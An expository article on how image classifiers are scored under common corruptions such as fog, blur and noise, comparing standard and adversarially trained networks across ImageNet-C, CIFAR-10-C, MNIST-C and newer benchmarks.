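Researchers usually multiply corruption error (CE) and mean corruption error (mCE) by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on each. Lower scores are better. Across the five severities, AlexNet gets 81.9% of foggy images and 56.5% of brightened ones wrong. ResNet-50, a later, widely used network, gets about 54% and 32% wrong, which gives it a CE of 66 for fog and 57 for brightness. Its mCE is 76.7.

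A classifier can achieve a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. A second measure therefore subtracts the clean error rate first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c(f)=\frac{E_c(f)-E_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)}{E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})-E_{\mathrm{clean}}(\mathrm{AlexNet})}$$

The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions. A network can have a lower CE than AlexNet but a higher relative CE. On JPEG-compressed images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of about 47% and AlexNet 60.7%, so ResNet-50's CE is 77. On clean images, their error rates are 23.9% and 43.5%. Compression therefore raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 23 points and AlexNet's by about 17, and ResNet-50's relative CE is 132. Its relative mCE over all 15 corruptions is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better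 overall accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a remedy for one corruption can worsen performance on others. When they ran a denoising algorithm on the images before classification, ResNet-50's mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They say the likely reason is that the algorithm removed fine detail even from images without noise. A benchmark containing only noise would not have revealed this problem.

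### How the score can decide the verdict

Yin and colleagues tested a standard network and an adversarially trained one on the same CIFAR-10-C images. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but mCE, calculated with the standard model instead of AlexNet as the reference, worsened from 100 to 108.

Ford and colleagues made a similar comparison and reported more decimal places. Their results for two corruptions show how this can happen.

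| Corruption | Standard model's error | Adversarially trained model's error | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 9.6% | 27.3% | +17.7 | 2.8 |
| Glass blur | 48.9% | 19.8% | −29.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 29.3% | 23.6% | −5.7 | 1.6 |

Over these two corruptions, adversarial training prevents more errors than it causes, so average accuracy rises. The mCE, however, averages the ratios. A ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no fixed upper limit, and it becomes large most easily where the reference model makes few errors. The standard model makes few errors on fog, so the extra errors from adversarial training nearly triple the error rate there and outweigh the larger improvement on glass blur in the mCE.

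Likewise, two of the 15 corruptions change Yin's overall result from favourable to unfavourable. The largest ratios are for fog, where the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, and brightness, where it rose from 5% to 13%. The mCE over the other 13 corruptions would be 84, a clear improvement.

The choice of reference model matters a great deal when two models have different strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any reference would do, even a model that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates. But the adversarially trained model has an mCE of 114 when Ford's standard model is the reference, and the standard model has an mCE of 127 when the reference is the adversarially trained one, so each looks worse than the other. A geometric mean of the ratios avoids this contradiction and puts the adversarially trained model's errors at 93% of the standard model's.

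Average accuracy suits someone who expects all the corruptions to occur equally often. Mean corruption error (mCE), with the standard model as the reference, gives more weight to losses on corruptions that model handled well, which helps someone considering replacing it. Both measures average over corruptions, so neither can show whether adversarial training replaces one weakness with another.

Error rates on corrupted images also depend on clean accuracy. In Ford's results, the standard network misclassified 6.0% of brightened images, while Mądry's adversarially trained network misclassified 12.9%. But Mądry's network gets 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, so brightening added only 0.2 points to its error rate. Fog added nearly 15 points to its error rate and about 5 to the standard network's. Subtracting the clean error distinguishes these two cases, but it can also make a model with poor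 clean accuracy look good, because such a model has less accuracy to lose.

The relative measure can also exaggerate. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer's standard network averaged 91.2% accuracy, and a network adversarially trained with PGD averaged 80.1%. The second network made about 2.3 times as many errors, but its relative mCE was 449. Much of this comes from brightness, which lowered the standard network's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 53.8. That ratio of 28 contributes 189 of the 449 points.

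Adversarial training still lowers average accuracy on MNIST-C. Two other adversarially trained networks averaged 78.9% and 81.1%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops and no significant overall gain on MNIST-C, from a set of networks that included one trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Mu and Gilmer pointed to a shortcut that earlier researchers had found in Mądry's MNIST network. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so a network can cancel small ℓ∞ perturbations by treating everything below mid-grey as black and everything above it as white. Brightening an image can push its black background past that threshold. The shortcut doesn't work on colour photographs, which contain many intermediate values. This may be why adversarial training lowers average accuracy on MNIST-C but raises it on CIFAR-10-C.

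Averaging over five severities also hides any point at which one method overtakes another. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on MNIST digits that were clean or very slightly noisy, then tested them on ten increasing strengths of Gaussian noise. At the fourth strength, with a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best networks from a training method called CAD averaged 94.1% accuracy, and the best from another method, Mixup, averaged 93.2%. At the next strength, 0.40, CAD fell to 78.7% and Mixup to 84.1%. By 0.48, Mixup led by more than 10 points. A benchmark that tests a single strength could favour either method, depending on the strength chosen.

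### When saving the images changes the result

Ford and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-C also depend on how the images are stored. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage that is hard for a person to see. Ford's group trained Inception v3 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, then tested it on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory and passed the result straight to it, but only 10% when they used the published files.

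Training on noise looks much less useful when the network is tested on the compressed files. Across the five severities of Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. The network had apparently adapted to one exact form of noise and performed poorly when compression altered it slightly.

The file format can also hide a loss of accuracy. When images were corrupted in memory, training on noise lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the published files, the two networks scored almost the same, at 52.4% and 52.3%. Someone who used only the files would have missed this loss, which is the kind of trade-off that Gilmer and Hendrycks allege for adversarial training.

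CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store the pixel values without compression. Yin and colleagues avoided it on ImageNet by applying the corruptions in memory. Their scores are not comparable with scores on the stored ImageNet-C files, even for the same network and the same nominal corruption.

### What the fifteen corruptions leave out

Each ImageNet-C picture has one corruption, apart from the compression. Real conditions often combine several. A photograph taken in the dark, for example, is both dim and noisy, so Li, Hong and their co-authors also built a low-light version of CIFAR-10 that changes brightness and noise together. The corruptions also don't vary with distance. In a real scene, fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby car, and a camera focused on the car blurs the hill.

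*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduces corruptions that take distance into account. For datasets without depth measurements, such as ImageNet, the method uses a neural network called MiDaS to estimate how far each part of the picture is from the camera. It then adds fog according to distance, or blurs whatever is too near or too far to be in focus. The ImageNet version has 12 corruption types. They are still artificial, and they depend on the quality of the depth estimates. Benchmarks of real photographs, covered in a later section, avoid both problems but lack control over what changes.

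Another drawback of a fixed list of corruptions is that a method may score better on them without training on them, because its training images happen to look similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images altered in various ways, none of them motion blur, and then tested the networks on motion blur. Geometric alterations, such as shifting a picture sideways, helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. The geometric alterations helped because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

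To measure such resemblance, they represented every alteration t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a standard network. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption c is then

$$d=\min_{a}\ \big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where a ranges over 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme. The formula uses the closest sample because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. They computed the distance for 512 training schemes, and a smaller distance went with fewer errors on most corruptions. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types in CIFAR-10-C.

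They then chose new corruptions that lie far from the old ones by this measure, and called the resulting sets ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. Training schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new sets, although some still beat ordinary training. If adversarial training works in the same way, it may succeed on noise partly because noise resembles its own perturbations, which also change many pixels slightly. ImageNet-C would then overstate how far the benefit extends, because three of its 15 corruption types are pixel noise.

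### Recent scores

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested networks on all three ImageNet sets. Early in training, their own method identifies the filters in a network's first stage whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the less stable filters with rearranged copies of the most stable ones. The table gives the mCE on each set. ConvNeXt-base is larger and newer than ResNet-50, and "modern training" means stronger data augmentation and better optimisation.

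| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| The same, with their method | 82.9% | 50.7 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

In their comparison, the last row has the best scores on all three sets. They describe their models as moderate in scale, so larger ones may do better.

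The gains from a better network and better training are about as large on the newer sets as on ImageNet-C, which suggests that they are not specific to the original 15 corruptions. Some other gains are less general, which testing on ImageNet-C alone would not show. When Yang, Shi and their co-authors combined their method with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, the mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar, and clean accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 74.9%.

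### When the corruptions are no longer new

ImageNet-C measures how a classifier copes with unfamiliar corruptions only if the classifier has not seen similar ones in training. ImageNet was a reasonably clean collection, but many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images that programs have gathered from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. A model trained on that collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such images before. Its score still indicates how well it handles blur, but is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of corruption.

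The LAION-C benchmark uses six distortions designed to be unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another redraws it as short vertical lines, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. The benchmark has 131,040 images in 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". A standard measure of the distance between two image collections, based on a network's internal representation of them, suggests that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. Its distance from LAION, a dataset of images collected from the web, is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

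Models also score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion might destroy the information needed to recognise the object. The LAION-C paper tests this by training a large model further on distorted images. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so these distortions leave much of the information intact.

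The best model tested, a very large network called EVA, averaged 67.5%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Nineteen people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, averaged 47.0%, and the best reached 55.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Some web-trained models therefore perform well even on distortions that were probably not in their training data, so familiarity cannot fully explain their success on the older benchmark.

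However, the models and the people tended to make mistakes on different images, so high accuracy on LAION-C does not mean that a model recognises objects as people do. When stickers covered nearly all of an object, some models still named it correctly, probably from traces of the background. Gilmer and Hendrycks would call such traces superficial statistics, and using them raises a model's score on a corruption benchmark as long as the corruption leaves them intact.

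The problem of familiar corruptions matters less for the results of Ford and Yin. They trained both their standard and adversarial CIFAR-10 networks only on CIFAR-10, without fog or low-contrast corruptions, so the differences between the networks reflect the training method.

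## What happens to accuracy under fog, low contrast, blur and noise?

The accuracy figures that Gilmer and Hendrycks quoted come from Ford and colleagues, who compared two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry's group released. Both are Wide ResNets, which have many filters in each layer. One had standard training and the other adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On unaltered test images, the standard network is about 95% accurate and the adversarially trained one 87.3%.

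### CIFAR-10

The table gives both networks' accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five severities, starting with the corruption on which adversarial training helped most.

| Corruption | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
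| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
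| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

Accuracy improved a great deal on noise and on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. It changed less on the other kinds of blur. It rose on Gaussian and zoom blur and fell by two points or less on motion and defocus blur.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on all eight corruptions where the standard network scored below 80%, and lowered it on the other seven. Part of that loss comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images, where it is about 8 points behind. The gap is no larger on brightness, but about twice as large on fog and contrast. Defocus blur lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about 4 points from its clean level, and the standard network's by about 10.

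The losses in fog and low contrast depend heavily on severity:

| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarially trained | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 93.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 44.2% | 85.7% | 55.3% |

The adversarially trained network is 8 points less accurate than the other network on clean images, and the gap is the same in the thinnest fog. The gap widens at every step as the fog thickens, reaching 32 points in the thickest fog.

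Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Those figures are for low contrast at the highest severity, and Yin and colleagues, a group that includes Gilmer, report them that way. The correct figures for fog at that severity are 76.6% and 44.2%, a slightly larger loss, so the mistake didn't help their argument. Leaving out the severity matters more, because a reader could take a 30-point loss to be the usual effect of fog, when the average over all five severities is 18 points.

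Training on random noise has the same weakness. Ford and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet on images with random Gaussian noise. It beat the adversarially trained network on noise, with more than 91% accuracy on speckle and shot noise, and did about as badly in fog, at 71.5%. In low contrast it was much worse, averaging 58.9% and falling to 19.4% at the highest severity. It also lost nearly 10 points on motion blur, where adversarial training had barely changed accuracy.

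### How much contrast accuracy was there to lose?

The loss in low contrast depends on which standard network is the baseline, though the loss in fog is about the same with either. Yin and colleagues tested what appears to be the same adversarially trained network, since its results match the scores above to within a tenth of a point on every corruption. Their standard network, also a Wide ResNet, scored 82.3% on contrast, 10 points below the one that Ford and colleagues used.

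Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) provide a third baseline in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a common choice in research on that norm.

| Study | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarially trained | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarially trained |
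|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 92.2% | 77.0% | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Yin and colleagues | 82.3% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Kireev and colleagues | 76.4% | 50.5% | 88.5% | 61.5% |

Against Yin's baseline, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 points on low-contrast images and 9 points on clean ones. Low contrast takes 14 points off the standard network's clean accuracy and 10 off the adversarially trained network's, so by this measure the adversarially trained network is more robust. Against Ford's baseline, low contrast is one of the two corruptions on which adversarial training does worst. A reader who compared Mądry's network with the ResNet-18 baseline of 76.4% would conclude that adversarial training does no harm in low contrast.

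Preprocessing may explain part of the spread. A network that first rescales every image to the same average brightness and the same spread of pixel values undoes much of a contrast reduction before classifying the image. The two networks in Ford's comparison come from the same group and probably share such details, so that comparison is more trustworthy. Kireev and colleagues also trained both of their networks, and they found a contrast loss of 26 points even though their baseline was the lowest of the three. The contrast loss is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than the size of the loss in fog.

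The ResNet-18 results also follow the rest of the pattern. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 83.8% on Gaussian noise and from 56.6% to 81.5% on glass blur, while accuracy on the other kinds of blur stayed level or rose by up to 3 points. Radii smaller than 0.5 gave a better average, as the next section explains.

The size of a corruption doesn't determine whether adversarial training helps. Kireev and colleagues found that, at the highest severity, impulse noise moves a CIFAR-10 image an average ℓ2 distance of 8.2, fog 10.2 and brightness 13.0, all far outside the radius of 0.5. Their adversarially trained network gained 28 points on impulse noise but lost 27 on fog and only 8 on brightness, the largest change of the three.

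### ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested adversarial training only on small images because they could find no public ImageNet network with real resistance to attack. In 2020, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported results for two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other groups had since produced, a ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 had an added denoising layer, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of its results. The table leaves out snow, frost and elastic distortion.

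| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Shot noise | 27.0% | 19.1% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| Impulse noise | 23.8% | 12.4% | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Motion blur | 38.7% | 30.4% | 48.4% | 30.9% |
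| Zoom blur | 36.2% | 31.4% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 58.8% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Both networks lost about 10 points on average, whereas the CIFAR-10 network gained nearly 5. Fog and low contrast account for roughly half of the total loss. The networks are close to useless in fog, where their accuracy averaged 5% over severities that include the mildest. The CIFAR-10 network classified 44% of images correctly in the thickest fog, but it had only ten categories to choose from.

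The gain on noise also disappeared. The ResNet-50 lost 8 to 11 points on each type, and the ResNet-152 stayed level on two types and lost 5 points on the third. Image compression may be part of the reason, because these tests used the published, compressed ImageNet-C images, on which Ford's noise-trained network had lost most of its advantage. But compression can't fully explain the result, because an AlexNet in the same paper gained about 9 points on every type of noise with the same files. It was trained with universal adversarial training, in which the attacker looks for a single perturbation that causes errors on many different images. Its average accuracy rose slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%, but its accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3% in fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% under low contrast.

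A network can become more resistant to noise without losing much accuracy in fog. The researchers also further trained a standard ResNet-50 on images with strong Gaussian noise, leaving half of each batch clean. Its accuracy on the three noise types rose to between 57% and 59%, while its accuracy in fog fell only from 46% to 44% and its accuracy at low contrast stayed at 39%. The clean images may help preserve accuracy in fog. When Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on Gaussian noise, accuracy in fog was 78.7% with half the images left clean and 71.5% with noise in all of them.

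Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier found that adversarial logit pairing improved corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet. This variant of adversarial training also trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* notes that later tests found the method doesn't improve resistance to attack. The gain on corrupted images may be real, but it is poor evidence about networks that do resist attack.

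### MNIST

The results differ again on handwritten digits, where adversarial training lowered accuracy under three of the four kinds of random disturbance that Ford and colleagues tested. They compared a standard network with Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network. The two were almost equal on clean digits, with the standard network scoring 99.2% and Mądry's 98.4%. Under pepper noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels, the standard network scored 81.4% and Mądry's 27.5%. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard network scored 96.9% and Mądry's 78.2%. Noise made up only of the 100 main patterns by which the digits vary reduced the scores to 63.3% for the standard network and 47.1% for Mądry's. Mądry's network did better under the fourth disturbance, random distortions that shifted the pixels around, scoring 93.2% against 89.5%.

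Adversarial training thus made this network worse at handling noise, which is the one thing it reliably improves on CIFAR-10. The likely reason is the mid-grey threshold described in the previous section. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels above 0.5, and a network that uses this threshold would turn each of them into a fully white speck.

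The MNIST-C scores in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* fit this explanation. Mądry's network scored 55% on impulse noise, against 96% for a standard network of the same design, and 27% on brightness, against 88%. In fog it did better than the standard network, with 63% against 50%, perhaps because the threshold removes haze that stays darker than mid-grey. A network trained against ℓ2 perturbations came closer to the CIFAR-10 pattern, scoring 97% on impulse noise, against 96% for its standard counterpart, but only 64% in fog, against 79%. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them past the threshold, so thresholding gives much less protection. The odd results on MNIST therefore seem to come from combining near-binary images with ℓ∞ training, and they are weak evidence about photographs.

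### Fog and blur need separate verdicts

There is good evidence that adversarially trained networks fail in fog on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since all the networks above do. On MNIST, whether they fail depends on the norm used in training.

The claim that adversarial training lowers accuracy is wrong for blur on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on glass blur rose by at least 25 points in both sets of experiments, and accuracy fell by no more than two points on any kind of blur. On MNIST-C, Mądry's network matched its standard counterpart on motion blur and was 2 points behind on glass blur. Adversarial training usually lowered accuracy on blurred images only on ImageNet. In eight comparisons across the two ResNets, the adversarially trained network did better in just one, the ResNet-50 on glass blur.

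Much of the ResNet-50's loss has little to do with blur, however. It already trails the standard network by almost 15 points on clean images, with 60.5% accuracy against 75.2%. It trails by only 8 points on motion blur and 5 on zoom blur. These gaps would shrink somewhat anyway, because both networks misclassify most blurred images, but they are no evidence that blur is a special weakness. The gap is wider on defocus blur, at 17 points for the ResNet-50 and 23 for the ResNet-152, which also lost 17.5 points on motion blur. All of these losses are much smaller than those in fog, where the ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 each lost at least 40 points.

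## Does the damage depend on how strong the adversarial training is?

Most of the networks that did so badly in fog had learned to resist attacks of a standard size, such as an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Researchers chose those radii to study attacks, and there is no particular reason to use them for corruptions such as fog or blur. Kireev and colleagues based their reply to the pessimistic results on this point, objecting that earlier studies had tested publicly available adversarially trained networks on corruptions without adjusting the radius.

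Kireev and his co-authors trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. With standard training, the network averaged 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. With adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, it averaged 73.8%. (The 4.6-point gain that Ford and colleagues found at this radius came from a larger network with different training settings.) At 1/255, where the attacker may change each pixel value by a single level, it reached 82.7%. They attribute the difference to the larger radius reducing accuracy on clean images, which in turn lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

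Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, ran a second sweep on CIFAR-10-C and found the same shape.

| ℓ∞ radius in training | Kireev, ResNet-18 | Sridhar, ResNet-18 | Sridhar, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% | 81.8% | – |
| 2/255 | – | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
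| 12/255 | – | 69.4% | 68.5% |

The two groups' adversarially trained ResNet-18s score within two points of each other, but their standard networks differ by almost nine. Whether training at 8/255 helps or hurts on average therefore depends mostly on which standard network is the baseline. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the advantage of a small radius over a large one, because that comparison only involves adversarially trained networks.

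### The fog loss begins at the smallest radius

Kireev et al. also varied the ℓ2 radius and reported results for each corruption separately. Their best radius was 0.1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that size changes each color value by less than half a level on the 0–255 scale.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
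| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

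At radius 0.1, the adversarially trained network beats the standard one on 12 of the 15 corruptions. It loses 1.3 points on brightness, close to the 1.5 points it loses on clean images (93.6% against 95.1%). It loses 11 points on fog and 13 on low contrast, and the drop in clean accuracy is too small to explain those losses.

Accuracy in fog and low contrast falls at every step of the sweep, starting with the smallest radius. The fog loss at radius 0.01 is only 1.8 points, which could be chance in a single network, but the steady decline afterwards makes that unlikely. As the radius grows, each point gained in average accuracy comes with a larger loss in fog. Average accuracy first rises by 3.6 points while fog accuracy falls by 1.8, then rises by 3.7 while fog accuracy falls by 5.9, and then rises by 1.5 while fog accuracy falls by 3.3. Beyond radius 0.1, both fall.

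Someone who cares about the average score should therefore use a small radius, though anyone who expects a lot of fog might prefer no adversarial training. Kireev and his co-authors wrote that ℓ2 adversarial training helps in each of the four groups of corruptions. Weather is a slight exception in their own scores, where the average slips from 86.3% to 85.8% because the loss on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost.

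The benefit nearly disappears on larger photographs. Kireev's group used ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories, because trying so many radii on the full set would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ radius, and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 gain came from the harsher corruptions. Compared with standard training, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.1% at the mildest severity but rose from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and these results are still far better than the 10-point losses on full ImageNet at standard radii. On ImageNet photographs, a small radius seems to avoid most of the damage but improve accuracy on corrupted images only slightly.

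### Confidence on corrupted images

A classifier also gives a confidence for each answer, and a wrong answer in bad weather is less dangerous if the confidence drops too. The expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

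Kireev and his co-authors measured this error for their most accurate networks, both before and after temperature rescaling, a standard correction that divides a network's output scores by a single number. They tuned that number on clean images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | After rescaling | ImageNet-100-C | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.6% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 10.8% | 6.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
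| ℓ2 adversarial | 10.5% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 6.5% |

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training makes the network's confidence much better calibrated, and this advantage remains after rescaling. Calibration error on clean images rises slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9% with ℓ∞ training and 3.7% with ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ∞ training makes calibration worse, and the slight benefit of ℓ2 training disappears after rescaling.

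Low calibration error is not enough to recommend a network. On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error tended to keep falling as the radius grew, even where accuracy also fell. A classifier that gave all ten categories equal probability for every image would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

### Keeping clean and adversarial images apart

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that adversarial training lowers accuracy because networks normalise clean and adversarial images together. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer by its mean and variance over the current batch. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so statistics computed over a mixed batch fit neither kind well.

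Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares everything else. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm attacks a clean batch, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. It computes the loss on the clean batch with the main layers and the loss on the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
3. It adds the two losses and updates the network to lower the total.

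After training, the researchers discard the auxiliary layers, so the finished network treats every image as it treated clean ones.

Training EfficientNet-B3 on adversarial images alone lowered its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp raised clean accuracy on every network in the EfficientNet family, which runs from the small B0 to the large B7. The gain was at most 0.4 points on networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 on those larger. B7's clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4 to 52.9. For B0 to B5, mCE fell by between 2.1 and 6.1 points.

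All these networks, with and without AdvProp, were also trained with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations that an algorithm selected to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp thus combines well with augmentation. But AutoAugment includes changes to contrast and brightness, which overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, so the results can't show how AdvProp would handle those corruptions without AutoAugment.

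Kireev and colleagues removed this overlap by training with only mirrored and cropped pictures. Their AdvProp ResNet-18 scored 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as ordinary adversarial training, but its results on individual corruptions differed. Its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, against 88.5% for the standard network and 77.5% for the best ℓ2 network. In low contrast, accuracy still dropped from 76.4% to 68.6%, and on Gaussian noise it scored 77.0%, against 83.4% for ℓ2 training.

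This is the clearest sign so far that a network can learn from adversarial images without losing accuracy in fog. But the result comes from one network on small images, and AdvProp adds both clean images and separate normalisation to ordinary adversarial training. Kireev's group tried adding clean images without separate normalisation and found no benefit on average, but they gave no separate result for fog. AdvProp also takes longer to train, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) proposes ways to reduce the computation in its most demanding steps.

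### Measuring perturbations by how different they look

Pixel norms are a poor guide to how much a corruption disturbs a network: the ℓ2 norm ranks severe brightening above severe fog. A measure called LPIPS, for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", compares how a network responds to two images:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) is the activity in layer l for image x, and α_l is the weight of that layer. By this measure, the most severe fog is 2.5 times as far from the original as the most severe brightening.

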